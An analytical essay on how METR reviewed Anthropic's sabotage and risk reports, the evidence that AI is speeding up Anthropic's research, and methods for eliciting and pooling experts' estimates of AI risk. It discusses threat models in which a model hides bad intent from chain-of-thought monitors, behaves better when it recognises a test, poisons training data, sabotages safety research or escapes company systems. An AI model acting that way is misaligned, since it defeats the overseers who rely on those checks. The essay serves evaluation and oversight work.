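Anthropic's pilot report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself against its developer's intentions and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report examined nine ways this could happen, including poisoning the training data of later models, planting hidden flaws in code and escaping from the company's computers. It gave three general reasons to think all nine were less likely: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its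 reasoning during such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged each claim on three dimensions. "Adequacy of information" covered whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly or left gaps that it could easily fill. "Analytical rigor" covered whether the reasoning supported the claim and whether Anthropic was realistic about the strength of its case. "Agreement" covered whether there was strong support for the claim, in the report or anywhere else, so METR could endorse a conclusion for reasons Anthropic never gave.

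METR also graded each problem it found as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real doubt about one claim but does not change the key conclusion, and a critical issue would probably change that conclusion.

The review took about two months. METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of its thresholds. It also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions the argument depended on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. For example, METR asked whether anyone had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, and whether Anthropic had ever seen the model deliberately perform badly in a test. METR was not free to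 publish the answers.

The checklist uncovered a mistake. Many safety arguments rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, because a monitor can search it for signs of bad intent. But if training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

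METR's other checks were more limited. Anthropic let METR interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4.

The published review raised three significant issues. Anthropic had argued that a model with hidden motives would have to plan its deception without writing anything down, which seemed beyond Opus 4. METR replied that such a model might not need a plan, because training could give it a habit of leaving bad intentions unstated. For the same reason, a model might recognise a test without writing that it had, so METR thought Anthropic was too confident in its alignment tests, which look for goals the developer did not intend. The third issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the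 difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR thought existing models might be able to do either if the company took no precautions.

METR also raised nine minor issues, some of which show how evidence can look stronger than it is. Anthropic had cited how easily Opus 4 could be tricked into breaking its rules as a sign of limited ability, but METR thought this was almost no evidence of its ability either way. Anthropic had also tested its auditing methods on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The auditors caught them, but the misbehaviour was so common and easy to trigger that METR learned little about whether the auditors would notice rarer or subtler problems.

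METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. These reasons become weaker as models become more capable.

An earlier draft of the review had listed 17 minor and six significant issues. Anthropic fixed many of them before publication, which improved the report but meant outsiders could not see how well the company had reasoned without help. For the next two reviews, METR instead assessed each report both as first received and after revision, published both assessments, and recommended the first one to readers.

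### Opus 4.6 and several quiet weeks

Anthropic shared its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 with METR on the basis of a version dated February 11, 2026, and a revision dated March 3. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but had more doubts about the reasoning than it had in the pilot. Its main disagreement was about the alignment tests. METR again suspected that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. It also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and inferred that there might be more.

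METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it said several of the supporting claims were weak without further analysis and experiments. It also said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks, with no major incident and no dramatic new ability discovered.

Those quiet weeks after release are evidence, since millions of conversations can reveal faults that a laboratory never thought to look for. But nobody has this evidence when deciding whether to release a model. It is also more informative about open misbehaviour than about the hidden sabotage that the report was meant to rule out. A reviewer who had to give a verdict on release day would have had only the argument that METR found weak.

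### The staff survey behind the May 2026 verdict

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report dealt with another danger, that a model might automate research and development. If AI could do research by itself, dangerous abilities might appear faster than anyone could prepare for them. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Its evidence included an internal survey of staff about their use of Opus 4.6.

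METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

If 20 employees are asked whether the model could replace a researcher and all of them say no, as many as 14% of all staff might still say yes, at 95% confidence. A yes-or-no question also misses differences of degree, because an employee who thinks the model can do a tenth of a researcher's job and one who thinks it can do nine-tenths would both answer no. The survey could therefore give the same reassuring result for several models in a row and then change abruptly. The effect of framing is harder to assess from outside, but staff may answer differently if they know that a yes would oblige their employer to adopt stricter safeguards.

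METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. A single answer matters in a small survey. If one of the 20 employees in the example had left the question blank but would have said yes, counting that answer as a yes would raise the upper limit from 14% to 22%.

People's estimates of their own speed are unreliable partly because "faster" can mean several things. In its own survey, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR had expected the speed estimate to be higher. Someone with an AI assistant may finish three times as many tasks, some of which would not have been worth doing without it. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt even the lower figures.

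METR's objection to the overall argument was more fundamental than its objection to the survey. Anthropic had considered whether AI could fully automate research, but AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could automate all of it. A company whose researchers work twice as fast with AI will build models with dangerous abilities sooner, even if no model can replace any of those researchers.

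METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion if it had had only the report to rely on. It agreed because its own tests had indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields since its release.

A bad argument can matter even when its conclusion is right, because companies reuse their arguments. A method that would rate almost any model as safe is correct about a weak model, but it would also rate a dangerous one as safe. METR therefore recommended a larger survey with different framing and finer answer options, and asked Anthropic to report other indicators that would give earlier warning of progress.

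Outsiders could not have reached this verdict in the same way. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including the survey, internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence in other work with the company, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to keep it private.

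### From faster coding to faster research

METR's own staff disagree about how to calculate a speed-up. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much this had raised a researcher's total output. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he applied several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled output.

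A simple model shows why the assumptions matter. Let research output equal *C*ˢ × *W*¹⁻ˢ, where *C* is the amount of code, *W* is all other work and *s* is the importance of code. If code grows eightfold and other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of 8ˢ.

| Importance of code (*s*) | Growth in research output if all the extra code is useful | Growth if AI code is twice as wordy |
|---|---|---|
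| 1/4 | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 1/3 | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 1/2 | 2.8 times | 2 times |

Nobody can measure *s* directly, and the agents may also have changed what is worth coding. Kwa says that the assumptions and conclusion are his own opinion and that others at METR disagree. He also discloses that Claude, Anthropic's own model, had checked the mathematics but no other person had.

Staff at Anthropic had reported larger gains. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what a claimed fourfold gain would mean. On a straightforward reading, Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all AI assistance if each technical employee could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The author considered a gain of that size very unlikely. The claim is much harder to accept in this form than as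 a vague "four times as productive". This suggests that many employees meant something weaker when they answered.

### A lighter review of misalignment

In August 2026 Anthropic published its second, 186-page Risk Report, covering February to July. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low" (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

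Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a more layered argument than the pilot did. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It claims only that the company's defences would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment had gone unnoticed. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, the problem METR had raised in both sabotage reviews.

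METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) only on the company's internal version of the report, and called their review relatively lightweight. The blogger thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* was that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

A reviewer who has only the document can test its logic but must take its facts on trust. In 2025, METR found the mistake about chain-of-thought training because it could ask for details and Anthropic went back to check. A similar error in the August report could have gone unnoticed in this review.

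Anthropic could also veto publication. It made no redactions, and after its comments Jurkovic and colleagues changed some wording and clarified a few points but kept all their conclusions. Even an unused veto can affect what readers learn. If a company would block bad reviews, the public would see only good ones and could not tell how many were missing. METR was able to publish its harsh verdict in May, which is some reassurance.

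### Low risk and a threshold that may have been crossed

METR returned to automated research on November 5, 2026, with a review of the August report's section on the subject and a much larger investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

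These two findings are compatible because a company sets an early warning threshold below the level at which it expects serious danger. Readers given only a verdict of "low risk" would not have known that the margin was shrinking. Anthropic had changed this threshold between its two Risk Reports, which complicates comparison with May.

METR also found that the public report understated the acceleration, according to *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ETV Bharat. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered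 a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out the uncertainty. A reader would conclude that the company had ruled out a doubling, when in private it had only judged one less likely than not. The difference matters more near a threshold, where a small error could change what the company has to do.

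Cotra, who works at METR but was not reporting her own investigation, went further than the review. After reading her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". thezvi quotes her statement in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Her evidence ran to October, whereas the review judged the models of mid-July.

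### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

For the larger investigation, METR staff worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They received benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency and computing power, headcounts, staff surveys and internal documents on research that AI had done by itself. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance, as Brinsa notes.

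METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Most of the estimates below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

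| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from other choices, such as how to model task difficulty, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to explain. The benchmark data therefore cannot establish a doubling, and METR's overall judgement also rests on evidence the public has not seen.

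METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Earlier scores may have understated what Anthropic's models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

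METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with substantial uncertainty. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause, but other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. The company's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

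The most dramatic number also came from staff opinion. In informal Slack polls, which employees answered with emoji, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

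The two figures need not conflict. Suppose AI speeds up 55% of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest unchanged, perhaps because researchers still have to wait for training runs. The whole job would then take 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the work would go only 2.2 times as fast. That limit would rise if AI took over more of the remaining 45%, which is why METR paid attention to signs that models would soon do more on their own.

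METR looked for other limits that might stop the acceleration within a year, such as shortages of computing power, data or new ideas. It found no convincing evidence of any, but it was not confident because its view had changed several times as it received more information. It also warned that AECI favours tasks whose results are easy to check, which could make progress look faster than it is on open-ended work, but further automation could make the estimate too low.

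Most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the project accept the doubling, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions uncertainty as well as internal disagreement. According to thezvi, the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which would make its conclusion more informative.

### Redactions and McCandlish's reply

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

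Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day of publication in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. He wrote that METR had reached its conclusions completely independently and that many of them matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

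That argument has some force, because if a training method had doubled the pace of progress, publishing it could lead every competitor to copy it. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Outsiders cannot see the redacted passages, so they cannot tell which were dangerous to publish and which were only commercially valuable.

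METR had faced a smaller version of this problem in 2025. In the pilot review, Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the scope of the redactions, the reasons for them, how they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether anything hidden was material to a disagreement. METR endorsed the redactions and persuaded Anthropic to describe some of the missing information in general terms. In November 2026, METR recorded the company's explanation but, as Brinsa points out, did not endorse it. Readers of the later assessment therefore had no outside opinion on whether the secrecy was justified, unlike readers of the pilot.

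thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full text. A regulator or a second evaluator bound by confidentiality could also read it and check whether METR's conclusions followed from the hidden evidence, without giving competitors details they could copy.

McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its scaling policy. In late November, Naam complained in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic had not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. Naam argues that AI performs much worse on real work inside companies than on benchmarks, so such data could help show whether the doubling extends beyond tasks that are easy to score.

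### Embedded evaluators and the terms of access

By autumn 2026, METR was working with Anthropic under three different sets of terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced the most generous set, under which a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives the details.

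| | Misalignment review | Acceleration assessment | Embedded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR can see | The internal risk report | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Tools and systems broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk staff |
| What Anthropic can do to the text | Veto it or redact any part | Redact any non-public information | Redact limited categories, without a right of prior approval |
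| What happened | No redactions | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence | Six METR staff started work |

The permitted redactions for the embedded team cover areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, which is much narrower than "any non-public information". If these terms had applied to the acceleration assessment, Anthropic might have had to leave in material such as interviews and headcounts. McCandlish stressed that the assessment had begun earlier and was separate from the embedding programme, so its redactions don't show how the new terms will work. The first serious test of those terms will be a finding that Anthropic would rather not publish and that doesn't clearly fit a permitted category.

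Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that they should neither hold shares in the company nor depend on it financially or operationally. By that standard, METR is at least mildly dependent, because it accepts free computing and model access from Anthropic. Anthropic also invited METR in and decides who else gets access. Embedding evaluators in the company may add social pressure, because people who share an office for months with those they evaluate can come to see problems the same way. They will also hear things that no document contains.

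Capacity is a more immediate limit. Examining one question at one company for the acceleration assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. The six embedded staff would be about a sixth of METR's workforce if it still has around 35 employees. OpenAI has also pledged to accept embedded evaluators, and METR cannot keep adding teams of that size.

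Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. More evaluators would ease the shortage, but they would not check one another's work if each took a different subject. Another body would have to examine the same redacted evidence and publish its own answer to the same question to show how far METR's judgement can be trusted.

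## Collecting and combining experts' estimates

If a second evaluator examined Anthropic's redacted evidence and disagreed with METR, someone would have to decide how to interpret the two answers. A panel of hundreds of experts poses the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers have developed elicitation protocols, which are planned procedures for collecting experts' estimates and reasons, and several rules for pooling the estimates into one number. The choice of rule alone can change that number almost fourfold.

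### Delphi rounds and the IDEA protocol

When experts meet as a group, the first number anyone mentions can anchor the others, junior members may defer to famous ones, and dissenters may keep quiet. In the Delphi method, which dates from the mid-twentieth century, each expert instead answers a questionnaire privately and gives reasons. An organiser sends everyone the answers and reasons without names, and the experts may then revise their estimates, usually over two or three rounds. Anonymity is meant to reduce deference and conformity, and exchanging reasons is meant to remove disagreements that arise only because people read the question differently.

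Experts still face some social pressure to agree. An expert who learns that most of the panel answered 5% may move towards 5% without having learned anything about AI, so convergence between rounds is weak evidence that the panel is getting closer to the truth.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi method that lets experts talk to one another. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues wrote *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* for conservation scientists, who often have to make decisions before they have good data.

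| Step | What happens | Bias or error it is meant to reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Each expert studies the question and makes a private estimate | Anchoring on other people's numbers |
| Discuss | The group compares its first estimates and the reasons for them | Misread questions, and evidence that only one member knew |
| Estimate | Each expert makes a second private estimate | Pressure to agree in front of the group |
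| Aggregate | The organiser combines the second estimates with a formula | Control of the result by the most forceful member |

Under IDEA, experts give four numbers for each quantity, in this order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two limits. Considering both extremes first makes it harder for an expert to anchor on her first thought. The fourth number addresses overconfidence, because people told to give a 90% range tend to make it too narrow. Suppose an expert answers 2%, 20%, 5% and 60%. To compare her range with that of a colleague who is 90% confident, an analyst can multiply the distance from her best guess to each limit by 90/60, which widens her range to 0.5% to 27.5%.

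Asking experts for a range works best for quantities that someone can later measure, such as the number of ransomware attacks next year. A range around the probability of a single catastrophe is harder to interpret, because no later event will show whether the true probability lay inside it.

The Sheffield method instead has a facilitator lead the group to a shared answer. *Had enough of experts?* (2024) describes one of its techniques, in which participants place chips in bins to build a histogram of their beliefs. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) calls this kind of consensus "behavioural aggregation", and calls combining estimates with a formula "mathematical aggregation". Group discussion can reveal that two members are relying on the same study, which a formula cannot detect, but it also brings back the pressures that Delphi was designed to avoid.

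### What the MIT Delphi panel estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method with 272 experts from 37 countries. The MIT-led team ran one round a month from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The experts rated 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed expertise in, so the number of raters per risk varied from 34 to 163.

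For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. The catastrophic level covered ten kinds of harm, including more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion and the global collapse of democracy. In later rounds, the experts saw histograms of the panel's answers, along with one another's comments and AI-written summaries.

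The researchers asked the panel about two scenarios. Under "business as usual", nobody adds safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The panel's mean probability of catastrophe under business as usual was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows four of the highest.

| Risk | Mean probability of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
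|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |

The assumed mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk, but five risks still had a probability of catastrophe above 10%, and none fell below 5%. The researchers deliberately left the mitigations vague, so one expert may have imagined a voluntary code and another a licensing system. They also note that the largest risks may have fallen furthest only because they had the most room to fall. The panel evidently expects ordinary precautions to cut the largest risks by about half, but a government cannot learn from its answers which precautions to adopt.

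A reader also cannot combine the 18 figures into a total, because the categories overlap and the study did not collect experts' estimates of the chance of at least one catastrophe. For example, a pandemic that terrorists caused with AI's help could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the other catastrophes happened only alongside the most likely one, the chance would be 21.5%.

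The team tested for consensus only on the questions about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it, which used five-point scales. Consensus required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and, according to the methods section, more than 60% to equal it. (A supplement gives the second figure as 50%.) Among the vulnerability ratings for groups such as AI users and developers, 81% of those with a median of "extremely vulnerable" reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference is arithmetical, because a median of 5 requires at least half of the answers to be 5, whereas a median of 3 can occur with few answers of 3.

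After three rounds, experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of the catastrophic level, especially for risks without historical precedents, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities.

### Who answered, and what they counted as a catastrophe

The MIT team invited 826 people from its own database or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others nominated themselves through a public form or joined through professional networks. People who volunteer to rate AI risks are probably more worried than most experts, and these volunteers rated the risks they had chosen to work on. The researchers acknowledge both problems. They also acknowledge that they selected participants for knowledge of AI risk rather than for a record of accurate forecasts. Only nine participants reported working for a frontier AI company.

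The severity scale puts very different harms on the same level. It treats a million deaths and a $100 billion loss as thresholds for the same category, which implies a value of $100,000 per life, far less than safety regulators in rich countries use. The researchers suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The scale also has no category for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. After a pilot, the researchers raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, but they left the top of the level below at $10 billion.

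The panel's headline figures are also means, so a minority of experts can raise them a lot. If 80 of 100 experts give a probability of 5% and the other 20 give 87.5%, the mean is 21.5%. The published interval of 16.9% to 26.4% doesn't rule out such a split, because it covers uncertainty about the mean, not the spread of opinion. About 120 participants claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities, and if all of them answered, the interval's width implies a standard deviation of roughly 27 percentage points. Since nobody can answer below zero, a standard deviation larger than the mean suggests that many experts gave low figures and some gave very high ones.

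For the same reason, one of the study's interpretations is doubtful. On average, the experts assigned substantial probability to both moderate and catastrophic harm, which the researchers take to suggest that the experts are uncertain how severe the harm will be. But the average would be the same if half the panel were sure of moderate harm and the other half were sure of catastrophe.

### Experts' estimates inside a causal model

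Like Carlsmith, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide a large risk into steps, but they ask a panel of experts to estimate each one. Their method has six stages:

1. Choose representative scenarios, such as a criminal group attacking a hospital with ransomware.
2. Divide each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
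4. Choose indicators of AI ability, at present mainly benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change at different levels of AI ability.
6. Combine the estimates into an overall risk.

For a cyberattack, the expected annual damage is the number of attackers × attempts per attacker × the probability that an attempt succeeds × the damage per success. Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, and each attempt must pass three steps with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 50%. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of success, so on average 50 succeed, causing $100 million in damage at $2 million each. If AI doubles the probability of passing the first step, the damage doubles to $200 million. If it also attracts another 50 groups, the damage reaches $300 million. Where attackers have several independent ways in, the model uses the probability that at least one works, so two ways in with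 probabilities of 20% and 10% give 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%.

The experts follow the IDEA protocol. In a typical question, they assume that a given benchmark task is the hardest an AI model can reliably solve, then estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to the model is to develop a certain kind of malware. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the researchers draw a curve through the answers. Anyone can then look up a new model's benchmark score and read the estimated risk off the curve without reconvening the panel.

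Murray and colleagues keep each expert's answers together when they combine the estimates. A computer repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for every step from that expert's ranges, and calculates the outcome. Multiplying the averages for each step instead could give too low a result, as with the correlated premises in Carlsmith's argument. Suppose an optimist about AI's usefulness to attackers gives each of three steps 90% and a sceptic gives each 10%. The average for each step is 50%, which gives 12.5% for the whole attack. The optimist's estimate for the whole attack is 73% and the sceptic's is 0.1%, which average 36.5%. The step-by-step result is only about a third of that because it includes combinations neither expert believes, such as the optimist's answer for one step and the sceptic's for the next.

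As a check, the researchers secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, along with the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer in a field with plenty of data. It also shows only that he could recognise a wrong number, which doesn't mean he could supply the right one.

The model does not account for routes to harm that nobody included, or for the likelihood that more criminals will try an attack once it becomes easier. Murray and colleagues expect it to underestimate risks in which a few rare events cause most of the damage, and recommend modelling those separately. The model's outputs are also reliable only if the benchmarks reveal a system's true abilities.

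### Too few experts, and language models as substitutes

Building one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the field it threatens. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed the obstacles to risk modelling. Some of the criticism comes from Murray, a co-author who helped design the method.

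Participants thought that estimates would mean little unless the experts had both kinds of knowledge, which is very rare. They considered generalist forecasters as a partial substitute but did not settle whether forecasters can judge, for example, how much a given AI ability helps with one step of a cyberattack. Jackson and colleagues add that modellers often turn to experts because existing tests measure the wrong things. Asking more people cannot fully make up for that, since experts also need data to base their estimates on.

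Adding detail to a risk model does not necessarily improve it. A model with five quantities has ten pairwise correlations, and one with ten quantities has 45. Most current models assume that all of these correlations are zero, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Participants doubted that more detail is worthwhile when the data are this sparse, because it can make a guess look precise. They also warned that risk models covering only some scenarios give something like a lower bound on the risk. A government could use such a figure to compare precautions, but not to show that a system is safe.

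Language models could supply estimates quickly and cheaply. Murray and colleagues gave one model five detailed profiles of cybersecurity experts, such as a professional attacker who tests companies' defences, and averaged the five answers. The model's estimates rose with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks and responded sensibly when the researchers changed the attacker's skill. Its estimates of AI's effect differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between two benchmarks that measure similar abilities. The model's estimates closely matched the views of one of two groups of human experts.

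These are mostly tests of consistency, and an estimator can be consistent but wrong. The match with human experts is also limited evidence of accuracy, because the two human groups evidently differed and nobody knows which was closer to the truth.

Five profiles of one model also provide less information than five independent experts. If the profiles' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging five of them reduces error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent experts would, and adding more profiles could not raise that number above 1.25. Using models from different developers would help more, though those models share much of their training data.

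Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of circularity, since the system estimating the danger is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. An AI model that recognised the purpose of the questions might give biased answers, as it might in a safety test. Policymakers may also distrust an automated estimate even when it is as good as a human one. AI's recent success in forecasting contests does not answer these objections, because most questions about catastrophe, unlike contest questions, never get a known answer to check forecasts against. For now, simulated experts are better suited to identifying which quantities in a risk model a human panel should spend time on than to replacing the panel.

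One proposal is to validate the models in parts. Researchers could compare a model's estimate for one step with the results of a randomised trial in which novices attempt that step with and without AI.

### Three ways to average five estimates

Suppose five experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The mean is their sum divided by five. The median is the middle answer. The geometric mean of odds converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability.

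| Pooling rule | All five | Without the 50% | Without the 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.2% | 6.5% | 19% |
| Median | 5% | 3% | 12.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 1.9% | 9.7% |

Removing the highest estimate cuts the mean by more than half, while removing the lowest raises it by only a quarter. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to very low estimates as well as very high ones. If the lowest estimate fell from 0.1% to 0.001%, the mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean of odds would drop below 2%. A single estimate of 0% would reduce it to zero, regardless of the other estimates.

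The mean is the right rule for someone who thinks that one of five experts is correct but has no idea which. Each expert then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the overall probability is the average of their estimates. The mean also suits decisions about expected losses, since if one expert seriously estimates a 50% chance of disaster, that should weigh heavily even if the other four disagree. But one careless or exaggerated answer can dominate. If one of the five answers 50%, the mean is at least 10%, however low the other estimates are.

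The median protects against extreme answers and describes the typical expert better than the mean does, but it ignores how far away the other estimates are. A panel with a median of 5% would have the same median if its top two estimates fell to 6% and 7%, even though the panel would be much less worried. The median probabilities of all possible outcomes also may not add up to 100%. If three experts are each certain of a different one of three outcomes, the median probability of every outcome is zero.

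The case for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether experts update on shared evidence before or after pooling their estimates. Suppose all five experts learn of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a coming catastrophe. By Bayes' rule, each should triple her odds. Pooling the new odds gives a probability of 11.2%, as does tripling the odds of the original pooled estimate of 4.0%. By contrast, the arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives 26.9% if the experts update first and 35.0% if they average first. The geometric mean of odds also treats the difference between 0.1% and 1% as a large disagreement, which is right if the experts chose those figures carefully. If both figures just meant "very unlikely", it gives the difference too much weight.

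All three results lie between the lowest and highest estimates, but the combined evidence can justify a figure outside that range. Suppose two experts both started at 1% and each rose to 10% after finding separate, independent evidence. Someone who knew of both findings should estimate 55%, but any average of the two estimates would be 10%. Experts on AI risk mostly rely on the same arguments and test results, so averaging is usually the safer choice.

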